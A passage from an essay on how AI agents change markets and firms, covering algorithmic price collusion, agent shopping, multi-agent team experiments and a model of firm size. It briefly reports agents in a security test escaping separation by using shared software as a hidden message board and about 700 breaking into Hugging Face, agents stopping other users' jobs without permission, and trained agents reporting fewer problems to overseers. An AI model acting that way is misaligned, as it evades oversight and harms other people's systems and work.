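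Independent errors leave the price almost right because they tend to cancel out across the market, but some households still get too much flour and others too little.

Some mistakes by AI agents can help the buyers they represent. Suppose a shop with no competitors sells mixers to two customers, who value them at $100 and $40, and it cannot tell them apart. Ignoring production costs, it earns $100 by charging $100 and $80 by charging $40, so it charges $100. If the first customer's agent wrongly refuses to pay more than $60, the shop can earn at most $60 by charging more than $40, so it charges $40 and both customers buy. Hadfield and Koh cite models in which such errors lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

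### Pricing software that stops competing

Sellers' software can raise prices. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues that found evidence of this among German petrol stations.

Retaliation is one possible reason. Suppose two bakeries sell the same cake, which costs $10 to make, to 100 customers a day. If both charge $20, each sells 50 cakes and earns $500. A bakery that cuts its price to $18 sells all 100 cakes and earns $800 that day. If the other bakery responds by cutting to $12 and the first has to match it, each earns $100 a day. The first bakery has gained $300 on one day and loses $400 on every later day. Human owners can work this out too, but a program that checks the other bakery's price every few minutes can respond before a price cut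 has won many customers.

The programs may also stop competing without any retaliation. A learning program tries various prices and drops those that seem to do badly. If it tries $18 on a day when the other bakery happens to charge $17, it may record $18 as a poor price and never test it again. Hadfield and Koh report research suggesting that programs settle on high prices because they experiment too little. Competition authorities would then have no agreement or threat to look for.

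Cowen expects suppliers' agents to try to collude, sometimes without the suppliers intending it, and doubts that the law has a simple way to stop them. Since collusion tends to break down, he predicts that some prices will climb for a while and then drop suddenly. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that a developer could sell competing firms an agent that is good at keeping prices high. Those firms would then set prices much as a single firm would, despite having separate owners.

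### Agents in commerce in late 2026

Large companies already use agents to deal with suppliers. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Buyers seldom have time to haggle over such low-value deals.

Shoppers seem more willing to let an agent search than to let it pay. In October, Mousicos (*Agentic AI*, 2026) took the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases. But Sandle (*AI shopping agents are reaching retailers*, 2026) reports that Black Friday figures suggest people are reluctant to let AI complete a purchase. Rothschild thinks researchers should judge searching and paying separately, because mistakes cost more when an agent can spend its user's money.

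Retailers disagree about whether to admit agents they do not control. Amazon blocks them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Walmart is putting a shopping agent on its own website, and PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) describes a similar service for smaller shops. These are bowling-shoe agents, which help retailers keep their customers. Other companies are building for agents that move between sites. Google has announced a protocol for AI-assisted purchases, according to EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026). PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) reports that start-ups have raised that sum to build internet services for agents. The contest Rothschild describes between closed platforms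 and an open network is therefore still undecided.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how closely agents' markets should connect to the rest of the economy. They call a market in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy", after the closed environments in which programmers test software. Such an economy can be planned or unplanned, and more or less open to the human economy. They think the world is heading for a large one that is unplanned and very open, so a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. One of their proposals is to give every user's agent the same budget in auctions for scarce resources, so that richer users cannot outbid the rest. But when Anthropic gave all its participants the same $100, those with the weaker model still got worse deals.

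## Teams and companies made up of AI agents

Agents that trade have to agree on a price, while agents that build something together also have to divide up the work, share what they learn and notice when the parts do not fit. Companies pay managers to handle this coordination. If agents could do it cheaply themselves, a firm might run on them with few employees. Otherwise, each extra agent makes more work for the people in charge.

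### What early tests found

In an early study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks (cited in Imas and colleagues). They traced the failures to poor design, agents working at cross-purposes and weak checking. But a failure rate alone cannot show that teamwork was the problem, because a single agent might have failed just as often.

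*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents. According to Imas and colleagues, adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Teams without coordination amplified early errors up to 17.2 times.

Teams of agents did better on work that divides easily. Fortune (2025) reported on Google research that tested agents on financial analysis. A team with one coordinator, which directed the other agents and handled all their messages, did 80% better than a single agent. A team with narrow roles and no coordinator did 57% better. Most of the gain therefore came from splitting up the work, and the coordinator added the rest.

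The models used in these tests are now about a year old or older. Experiments from late 2026 used more capable models and looked more closely at why teams fail.

### A check that was nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same software job. The agents had to write a program that reads hospital records and decides whether to treat each patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

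No program could do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445

Each run therefore showed which goal the agents had favoured. In the team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and assigned each to a different coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another.

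With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five or less with the two weakest. But on a second job, a news recommender that had to weigh page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot tell how a team will behave on one job from its behavior on another, or from tests of a single agent.

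Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. The sepsis teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they noticed the harm less often, and they were less likely to fix it when they did notice it. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap shrank to four points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, so these habits account for 84% of it. On the recommender, the same habits explained much less of the gap.

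Holmström's bakers shirked because they would rather rest, but these agents had no such wish. Each worked on its own part, like a baker who smells smoke from the oven room and keeps icing because the ovens are someone else's job. Designing agents that do not shirk will therefore not solve this problem.

A group chat did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone and to put one coding agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program. In economists' terms, the team needed someone with a decision right over the whole program. The written requirements made the agents more cautious, and the safety lead got them testing again. A similar arrangement, with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of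 command, worked in ten simulated consulting jobs. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

It also matters who decides last. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain may correct an error or introduce one. The best order puts last whoever has the highest ratio of correction rate to new-error rate. Suppose 30% of a bakery's orders start out wrong. An AI agent corrects 60% of the wrong orders it sees but spoils 10% of the right ones, a ratio of 6. A clerk corrects 50% and spoils 5%, a ratio of 10. If the clerk checks last, 13.6% of orders end up wrong, compared with 15.6% if the agent does. The clerk should therefore check last even though the agent corrects a larger share of wrong orders, but a better agent could reverse that order.

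### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users wanted different things from the same limited resource. They compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. Scores are percentages of the best possible outcome, which for the clinic means that the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

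| What the users shared | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 30% | 64% | A lead told to favour the most valuable jobs |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | A common order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 71% | 84% | Firmer instructions about booking |

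In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and booked trips. A single agent honoured one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as a team did. The team's agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. In Radner's model, reading a message takes one step, which these agents often skipped.

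Paliskara and colleagues reran the group orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong. Trying again without changes corrected 46% of them, and letting only the team's lead place the order corrected 47%. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages corrected 73%. Having a lead therefore made little difference here, although it helped a great deal with the computing budget, where nobody had been setting priorities. A firm would need to know why its agents fail before choosing how to organise them.

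Larger teams did not get more work done. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents instead did too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so a measure of total output would have rewarded behaviour the affected users would resent.

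Messaging could even make agents less successful. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases when they could not message one another, compared with 70% when they could. The agents without messaging still had the shared patient notes, which may have given them enough information.

These results imply that firms have one advantage over markets. A firm can put a single agent in charge of its computing budget, while separate companies would first have to agree on an agent they all trusted and tell it what each of them needed.

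A further difficulty is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they see the same facts. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examined groups of nine agents that shared eight jobs. Groups that used the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. They completed 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions and 7.3 when each saw a different number, because the copies then had a reason to act differently. Gemini improved similarly, but Claude Haiku did not.

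### Teamwork or many attempts

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that made the final proof. Block employed roughly that many people before its cuts, but a large group of agents need not work the way a company does.

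Suppose each agent, working alone, had a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a proof. Among 10,000 agents that never communicated, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

This works only if someone can recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. A computer can check a formal proof, but no program can check 10,000 business plans in the same way.

Sharing matters much more if the proof has many steps. If it has ten, and an agent has a 10% chance of solving each one, a lone agent solves all ten once in ten billion tries, so 10,000 separate attempts would almost certainly fail. If instead only 100 agents work on one step at a time and share each solved step with everyone, the chance that all 100 fail at a given step is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and the group completes the proof more than 99.9% of the time. Again, the agents must be able to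 tell when a step is right.

It is unclear how much this kind of sharing helps large runs. Imas and colleagues cite Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and most of them to single agents that can work for a long time. They add that agents trained in groups easily end up working separately. Brown's figure is an insider's judgement about breakthroughs in general, so it does not show how the Navier–Stokes agents divided their work.

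Experiments can separate the two effects better. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared agents working alone with teams working side by side. On each task, 20 lone agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from using about 100. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the teams' score by 1.27% but the lone agents' score by only 0.64%. When the researchers divided 100 agents into equal teams, medium-sized teams beat both 100 separate agents and one team of 100.

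Larger groups have also done better as they grew, but the gains have shrunk. *Agensh* (2026) gave groups of agents six hours to reproduce existing software. On one program, a single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. The larger groups could also use far more computing in six hours, so the gain does not measure teamwork alone. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one model shared notes while searching for answers to difficult questions. Each copy's own score stopped improving at about five copies, but the score for their combined answers kept rising as more copies were added.

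Zarov and colleagues made the comparison fairer by matching the amount of text the agents could write. They trained a model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive agent that could hire up to eight specialists. The organisation did better than a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. It scored 39% on hard mathematical proofs, compared with 24% for the single agent, but was no better at coding. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Eight separate attempts, with a selector to pick the best, did about as well.

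The organisation's main advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time a single agent needed and just over half the time the eight separate attempts took. Radner's managers made a similar trade-off, doing slightly more work in total to get an answer much sooner.

Training also changed how the agents organised themselves. In software projects, team leaders rose from about 1% of hires to 11%, and agents reviewed one another's work in 67% of runs, up from 40%. Two other models without this training did worse on 12 of the 16 tests when Zarov and colleagues put them in the same organisation, so working together seems to be a skill that models can lack. The trained agents still refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of three tests they became less likely to report problems to the people overseeing them.

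The philosopher Toby Ord's *Swarm Scaling* (2026) found that adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer, though this comparison leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Imas and colleagues summarise its estimate as output that grows with team size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten agents would produce about three to five times as much as one. Ord also points out that the measurements stop before an agent's reasoning exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once. Beyond that point the agent has to condense its notes, and he guesses that larger groups would then compare more favourably.

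### Agents that run a business

An agent running a shop has to pay suppliers every week, so it is tested for longer than in a benchmark that ends after a few hours. Anthropic's office shops rarely lost money after the company improved the agent's model, records and instructions, but customers could still talk the agent into bad deals.

Imas and colleagues conclude from these shops and from a simulated vending business that agents' performance declines over long periods unless people build a lot of support around them. They report a similar pattern in office work, where models scored 67% on self-contained tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, but 24% on work with many steps. Those results come from 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since become better at long tasks.

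Whether such a business could cover its costs depends partly on how much support it needs. A shop that avoids losses only with engineers' help may lose money again once it has to pay for their time. Selling snacks to colleagues also leaves out most of what makes a company hard to run, such as raising money, hiring people and answering to a court.

### Specialists without a head office

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI agents to break up many companies, with networks of small specialists taking over work that large firms now do in-house. Both are founders of Mantix, which builds software for businesses of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

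Klein and Wieczorek describe a "headless" firm, in which the part the customer sees is separate from the part that does the work. Suppose a bakery owner tells her AI assistant that she wants a stall at Saturday's street fair. The assistant splits this into jobs and sends them to agents that each sell one service, such as permits, insurance or van hire. They all use the same protocol, a set of rules that lets different programs exchange requests and results. Klein and Wieczorek compare this arrangement to an hourglass, with personal assistants at the top, many specialist agents at the bottom and the protocol as the narrow waist.

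The protocol reduces the number of links that specialists must maintain. If 20 specialists were each linked directly to every other, they would need 190 links, and adding another specialist would take 20 more. With the protocol they need 20, and adding another takes one more. Klein and Wieczorek therefore predict that the cost of adding a specialist will stay roughly constant as the network grows, and that the coordination cost per task will not rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig used similar arithmetic to argue for a headquarters, but a shared protocol could save the same links without anyone owning all the cafés.

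AI also makes large firms cheaper to manage, so fewer links alone would not break them up. Klein and Wieczorek also rely on the argument that knowledge in fields such as law and medicine is going out of date at an increasing rate. If keeping up with new payroll rules costs $10,000 a year, a specialist with 100 clients can spread the cost at $100 per client, while a firm that does its own payroll pays the full amount. They expect large firms to survive where knowledge is stable, equipment is expensive or customers gather on one platform. The companies that supply the models could also become very large.

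Businesses have tried something similar by splitting their software into separate services. The cost of keeping the services compatible often cancelled out the benefit, because a change to one broke its links with others. Klein and Wieczorek think language models can avoid this problem by translating between incompatible formats.

Their theory also holds only if checking a job costs less than twice as much when the number of specialists doubles. Suppose it costs $2 to check each specialist's part and $1 to check that any two parts fit together. A job with four specialists then costs $14 to check, and a job with eight costs $44, more than three times as much. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their network loses its advantage in such cases. They expect firms to keep costs down by using the same tests for many jobs.

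In the sepsis experiment, the manager handed out eight separate parts of the job, much as the owner's assistant would, and the agents often failed to test whether the finished program was safe. This suggests that a headless firm would need an agent or a person with authority over the whole job, which would bring back some of the management it was meant to do without.

### Who answers for the work

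Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that work can move outside a firm while responsibility for it stays inside. They distinguish the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software sends it on, from the accountability boundary, where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result and signs it off. For example, an outside agent can read a company's invoices, but an auditor still has to sign off the accounts.

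Under one theory, a firm will buy a piece of work from outside agents if the result is easy to check and the supplier can take responsibility for it. If either condition fails, whoever has to answer for the result keeps control of the records and the review. Many jobs mix the two kinds of work. A law firm might use an outside agent for a first draft but keep control of the version it files in court.

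Checking outside work adds a cost to Coase's comparison that agents may not reduce. Suppose agents cut a bakery's cost of arranging outside help with allergen labels from $30 a batch to $10. The bakery is still liable for mistakes, so it spends another $25 rechecking each batch. Outside help then costs $35 a batch, while organising the work inside costs $30, so the bakery keeps writing its own labels.

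Responsibility can also protect a specialist from the assistant that sends it customers. An assistant that controls which services people see can favour its own or charge for access, a new form of the hold-up problem Williamson described. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a specialist is safer if it also owns the evidence and review procedures that make its work defensible, because a rival would have to copy those as well as the output.

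Firms that hand decisions to agents may also lose track of their own rules. A manager might tell one agent to approve every refund under $20, and a colleague might tell another to refuse refunds on cakes. A traditional office would have written both rules into its procedures, but here they exist only as instructions to software, with no owner and no record of changes. Hydari and Muzaffar call the resulting backlog "rule debt", because someone eventually has to find the rules, test them and settle the contradictions.

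They illustrate the theory with cases such as audit and clinical decisions. A stronger test would be to follow firms that adopt the same agents for two similar tasks, only one of which legally requires a signature. If the theory is right, firms should outsource more of the task that needs no signature.

### Names, records and liability

Paliskara and colleagues note that groups of agents have already acted outside their instructions and caused serious harm. The people harmed need someone to sue, and a business that deals with an unknown agent needs to know who will honour the contract. Hadfield and Koh point out that markets have long depended on legal identity. The Qin state imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax people, and ancient Athens let only registered citizens own land or enforce contracts in court. Companies today have to register before they can sue or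 be sued, but no such system exists yet for agents.

The simplest rule would require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is liable for whatever it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and employers are usually liable only for acts within the authority an employee has or appears to have. Those limits are hard to apply to an agent whose only instruction is to make $1 million. Owners would use agents more cautiously if they were liable for everything, but they would have less reason to find out what an agent might do if the law excused harm they could not foresee.

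Lawmakers could instead treat agents like corporations and let them sue and be sued in their own names. Hadfield and Koh say that an agent would then need assets that a court could seize. Suppose an agent with $5,000 in assets ruins a $50,000 wedding order. The customer can recover only a tenth of the loss, and the agent's owner has good reason to keep other money out of the agent's hands. Legal personhood could therefore protect owners more than customers unless the law also required agents to have enough capital or insurance.

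A reliable record of past conduct would let honest agents earn trust, as credit histories do for people. The record would have to be tied to a fixed identity, or an owner could replace an agent that had a bad record with a fresh copy under a new name. But if records were complete and permanent, an agent that once broke a contract by accident might never find work again, and customers might all choose the few agents with the longest good records. If agents can falsify their records, trust may break down altogether. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation then always fails among participants who stay in the market for a very long time, although it can sometimes survive among those who stay for a moderate time.

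AI agents inside one firm may need institutions such as contracts and money to work together. Human colleagues rely on informal understandings that someone who helps today can expect a favour or a bonus later. Neither is an incentive for an agent trained only to serve as many customers as possible. Hadfield and Koh report that learning programs cooperated better when they could write formal contracts, and they ask whether agents will also need some kind of money or record of favours.

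AI agents may need licences for some work, as doctors and lawyers do. Governments could require special training for agents that handle finance or run power grids, or allow agents to trade only on approved platforms. To set such standards, officials would have to know how the models behave. Hadfield and Koh argue that judging an advanced model requires access to its data and training methods, which developers keep secret, as well as tests of the finished product. A car, by contrast, can be crash-tested without seeing the factory. Tax inspectors and drug regulators can already demand confidential records because the law sets out what firms must do, but governments would have to ask AI developers for information before knowing which rules they wanted to enforce.

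## Whether AI removes the limit on firm size

Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit gives firms a strong reason to keep expanding. Coase thought they stop expanding because larger firms are harder to manage, but Hadfield and Koh suggest that this difficulty may apply only to people.

Firms that run on copies of one AI model may avoid the limit on their size. Imas and colleagues note that copies represent information in the same way, so one can pass another its complete notes and half-finished work without summarising them. Their owner can also give them all the same objective. If a bakery chain ran on such copies, the thousandth copy might work with the others as easily as the tenth.

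But agents can coordinate well and still not do what their owner wants. Imas and colleagues describe security tests in July 2026 in which the testers meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but the agents found a shared store of software and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the testers would score them. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coordination among agents can help a firm grow only if the agents use it for the firm's business.

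### Learning from a firm's own work

Hadfield and Koh expect markets to become concentrated if a firm's costs keep falling as it produces more, because the largest firm can then undercut the rest. Data could have this effect. When a bakery's agents make deliveries, they leave records of what went wrong. The bakery can use the records to train better agents, which lowers its costs, wins it more customers and produces more records.

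Companies already use their sales data to forecast demand, but the gains shrink as the data grow. If a forecast's average error falls with the square root of the number of days recorded, a bakery that misses by an average of eight cakes after 100 days will miss by four after 400 days and two after 1,600. But Hadfield and Koh expect that agents learning to do the work itself will keep improving with amounts of data that no person could use. A firm can copy each improvement to all its agents.

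In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model this process for a whole economy. Data make automated tasks more productive and let firms automate new ones. Data from one task can help with another, so some industries may automate quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere. But in the long run automation is slow, even if machines eventually do everything, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it were inversely proportional to time, for example, a share of 10% after ten years would still be 1% after a hundred.

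This model does not show that one firm would end up with all the data. In *Data Economy and Market Concentration in a Model of Firm Dynamics*, Konishi (2026) found that as firms get better at using data, the largest firms' share of sales first rises and then falls. Veldkamp, Farboodi and colleagues found that a small firm can overtake a larger one if it collects more data from each sale and can finance its early losses. Data feedback therefore helps firms that learn quickly, which need not be the largest.

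### How conglomerates could appear suddenly

AI could also lead firms into new industries. An agent's skills may carry over from one field to another, and cheaper coordination would let a firm manage a wider range of activities. *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models firms that own scarce capabilities, such as a delivery network, which can help them compete in several markets. Firms can merge, split up or acquire capabilities that nobody owns yet. When no such move would be profitable, the size of the largest firm lies between an upper and a lower bound, and both bounds jump abruptly as markets come to value more of the same capabilities.

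In a simpler network, a small increase in the number of profitable mergers can cause a jump in the size of the largest firm. The network has a million businesses, each link joins a random pair that would profit from merging, and firms merge along every link. If businesses have 0.9 links on average, the largest firm will contain well under 1% of them. At 1.1 links it contains about 18%, and at 1.5 links it contains 58%. A bakery and a steel mill may have no direct reason to merge, but they can end up in the same firm through a chain of other businesses.

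Hadfield and Koh apply the idea to AI. If AI makes organisation cheaper, more mergers become worthwhile, and an economy of specialised firms could quickly become one with a few conglomerates. In the 2023 paper's main result, though, a change in what markets value causes the sudden shift. AI might also make it easier for the bakery to hire another company's delivery network, which would give it less reason to buy the company.

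### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues built a model in which firms can hire people, AI copies or both. All three researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. They present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. The model separates competence from coordination. Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows.

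In their worked example, a firm with m workers, human or AI, has

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

Here L is the firm's competence and y is its workers' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term combines what workers gain by building on their colleagues' work with what they lose by spreading their attention over more colleagues. If y is below 1, the loss exceeds the gain and grows as the firm gets larger.

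Output per worker peaks where one more worker adds as much through the division of labour as it costs in coordination. In terms of the formula, this is where 1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − y)/(1 + m), so

best size = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

L does not appear, so a firm whose workers all became ten times more competent would have the same best size as before.

| Average coordination, y | Best size | Output per worker at that size, if L = 1 |
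|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.8 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Rises without limit |

Near the threshold, better coordination changes a firm's best size much more than its productivity. When y is 0.99, a firm of 34 produces only about 2% less per worker than a firm of 174. A small disadvantage to being large, such as stricter regulation of large companies, could therefore keep firms far below the best size given by the formula.

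A firm that mixes people and AI also changes y when it chooses which to hire. If people's coordination is 0.75 and AI's is 0.95, a firm that is half AI has a best size of about 11, and one that is 80% AI has a best size of about 18. Coordination matters more in larger firms, so a growing firm has a reason to use more AI, which makes further growth worthwhile. But if a firm replaces people with AI that is competent but coordinates worse than they do, its average coordination falls and its best size is smaller.

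Imas and colleagues think this describes current AI, because Ord's early estimate of how teams of agents scale is well below the threshold of 1.

### How a mixed team can beat a more capable AI

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Both have coordination of 0.75. Coordinators score only 1 for each task but have coordination of 0.97.

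A firm's competence depends on its workers' average coding skill a and average writing skill b:

L = 2/(1/a + 1/b)

Competence is an average of coding and writing skill that is low if either skill is low, because good software with unusable instructions is worth little. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, and so does a firm of only coders. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for both skills, so its competence is 5. In teams of six, mixing coders and writers raises output per person from 5.0 to 13.8 and pay from 1.49 to 4.13, without changing anyone's skills.

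A coordinator would earn 0.70 by herself, less than anyone else. In a team with three coders and three writers, she lowers competence to 4.4 but raises average coordination to 0.78 and the best team size to seven. She earns 2.41 in that team, and the specialists earn slightly more than before. A test of individual skill would rank her last because it would not measure most of what she contributes to the team.

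An AI model in the example scores 4 for both tasks and has coordination of 0.78. Its competence is more than twice that of any person in the example. Seven copies working together produce 11.7 each, less than the 13.8 that each person produces in a team of coders and writers. The copies all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so adding more of them does not make up for any weakness. Imas and colleagues call the human team's advantage "mosaic intelligence".

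The companion essay *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) argues that tests of a single AI system are therefore little help in predicting when the economy will change. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, the researchers also tested 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, science and culture. Scores in one field hardly predicted scores in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

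People may not keep this advantage for long. The model allows only one type of AI, but a real firm could combine several AI systems with different strengths. AI can also fill the gaps in one person's skills, as the chatbot did in the Procter & Gamble experiment.

### Pay and jobs in the four cases

A team that produces more per person can still be undercut. In the example, running an AI copy costs 1, while a specialist earns about four times as much. Firms sell to two markets. In the "deep" market, buyers will take almost any amount at up to 0.30 a unit, while in the "niche" market, buyers want at most 200 units. People stop working if their pay would fall below 0.25, the value of whatever else they could do.

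Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI. "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is at least as competent and as good at coordinating as the average person working alone. "Supercompetent" AI is better than everyone at both tasks, and "supercooperative" AI has coordination above 1. Superintelligence is both supercompetent and supercooperative.

| Type of AI | Skill at each task | Coordination | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | People employed |
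|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 specialists, about 1 coordinator |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 specialists |

Minimal AGI can make the product for 0.20 a unit, so the deep market's price falls by a third. Everyone keeps their job, but specialists' pay drops by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. In a post about the paper, Imas predicts that AI's effects will likely show up in wages before employment or market structure.

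With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn more than specialists because they make very productive AI copies work better together. A coordinator's pay is

1/12 + (0.97 − 0.78) × ln(1 + 7) ≈ 0.48

The first part reflects her task skills, which are a twelfth of the AI's. The rest is her advantage in coordination, which is worth more in a larger team. If the AI coordinated better than she did, this part would be negative, which is why coordinators lose their jobs in the last two cases.

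Supercooperative AI takes over the deep market through a single giant firm, even though each copy is no more competent than the average person. Human teams survive in the niche market, which is too small for AI to gain as much from scale. They survive there even alongside superintelligence, because a specialist who earns 0.27 costs much less than an AI copy. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes AI around the threshold, and do not work out what happens to jobs if AI improves further.

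These jobs survive only if people will work for as little as 0.25. The table also measures pay against the cost of running AI, which stays fixed while the product becomes much cheaper. A specialist's pay buys about 14 units of the product both before AI and with supercompetent AI, but with supercompetent AI it would cover far less of her rent unless housing also became cheaper.

Some recent evidence fits the model. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which employment of junior staff in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 8% to 19%, mostly because firms hired less, and starting pay fell by 4.2%. Senior staff did not see similar falls. In the model, this would happen because AI can match more of what a beginner does. Another study found that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others of the same age, as we would expect if AI is competent but coordinates badly.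 But these start-ups also have a smaller share of managers, even though the model predicts that people who coordinate well become more valuable. Both could be true if each manager directs more agents.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raised the value of not working from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. Job losses can then be gradual or sudden, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms.

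In the gradual case, one firm uses both specialists and AI to supply the niche market. The AI coordinates much better than the specialists but has less task skill. When the AI's skill rises from 3 to 3.15, the number of specialists falls from about 4.6 to 2.4. Near 3.3, the firm employs no specialists, because their remaining advantage in skill no longer makes up for their weaker coordination.

In the sudden case, the AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves. Just before people lose their jobs, they work in teams of six that compete with AI-only firms:

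| AI's coordination | Output per AI copy | Output per person | Specialists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0 |

A 5% improvement in AI's output removes all 12 jobs because it makes AI-only firms cheaper than human ones. Employment does not fall beforehand, but specialists' pay does, from 1.14 when the AI's coordination is 0.80 to 1 by the time they lose their jobs.

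The drop is abrupt partly because every specialist in the example is equally productive and equally willing to leave. If some could earn more elsewhere than others, they would leave at different times. An economy could also go through both kinds of change, with mixed firms slowly reducing staff before AI-only firms replace the remaining human teams.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Imas and colleagues call their output formula a little "ad hoc", and they chose its numbers to make the example concrete. Their general model allows other formulas, but the numbers do not fit real companies. Amazon's 1.6 million employees would be the best size only if average coordination were about 0.999999. Either large human organisations are already very close to the threshold, or the formula leaves out something that lets them grow.

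The model leaves out hierarchy. A coordinator only raises her firm's average coordination. If a firm of 1,000 specialists hired one coordinator, that average would rise from 0.75 to about 0.7502, and the best firm size would still be six. In Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, by contrast, one expert can support a whole team.

How well workers coordinate also depends on how the firm organises them, and treating coordination as a fixed trait of each worker hides this. In the experiments on agent teams, the same AI models worked together much better under some arrangements than under others. A firm might therefore get past a limit on its size by reorganising its agents, without waiting for a better model. A measurement of coordination in one kind of team may not apply to another.

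The model also leaves out half of Coase's comparison, the cost of buying from another firm. If AI made contracts between companies as easy as handing work to a colleague, thousands of copies could work together for many owners. Even if one firm owned them all, it could leave many decisions to local managers.

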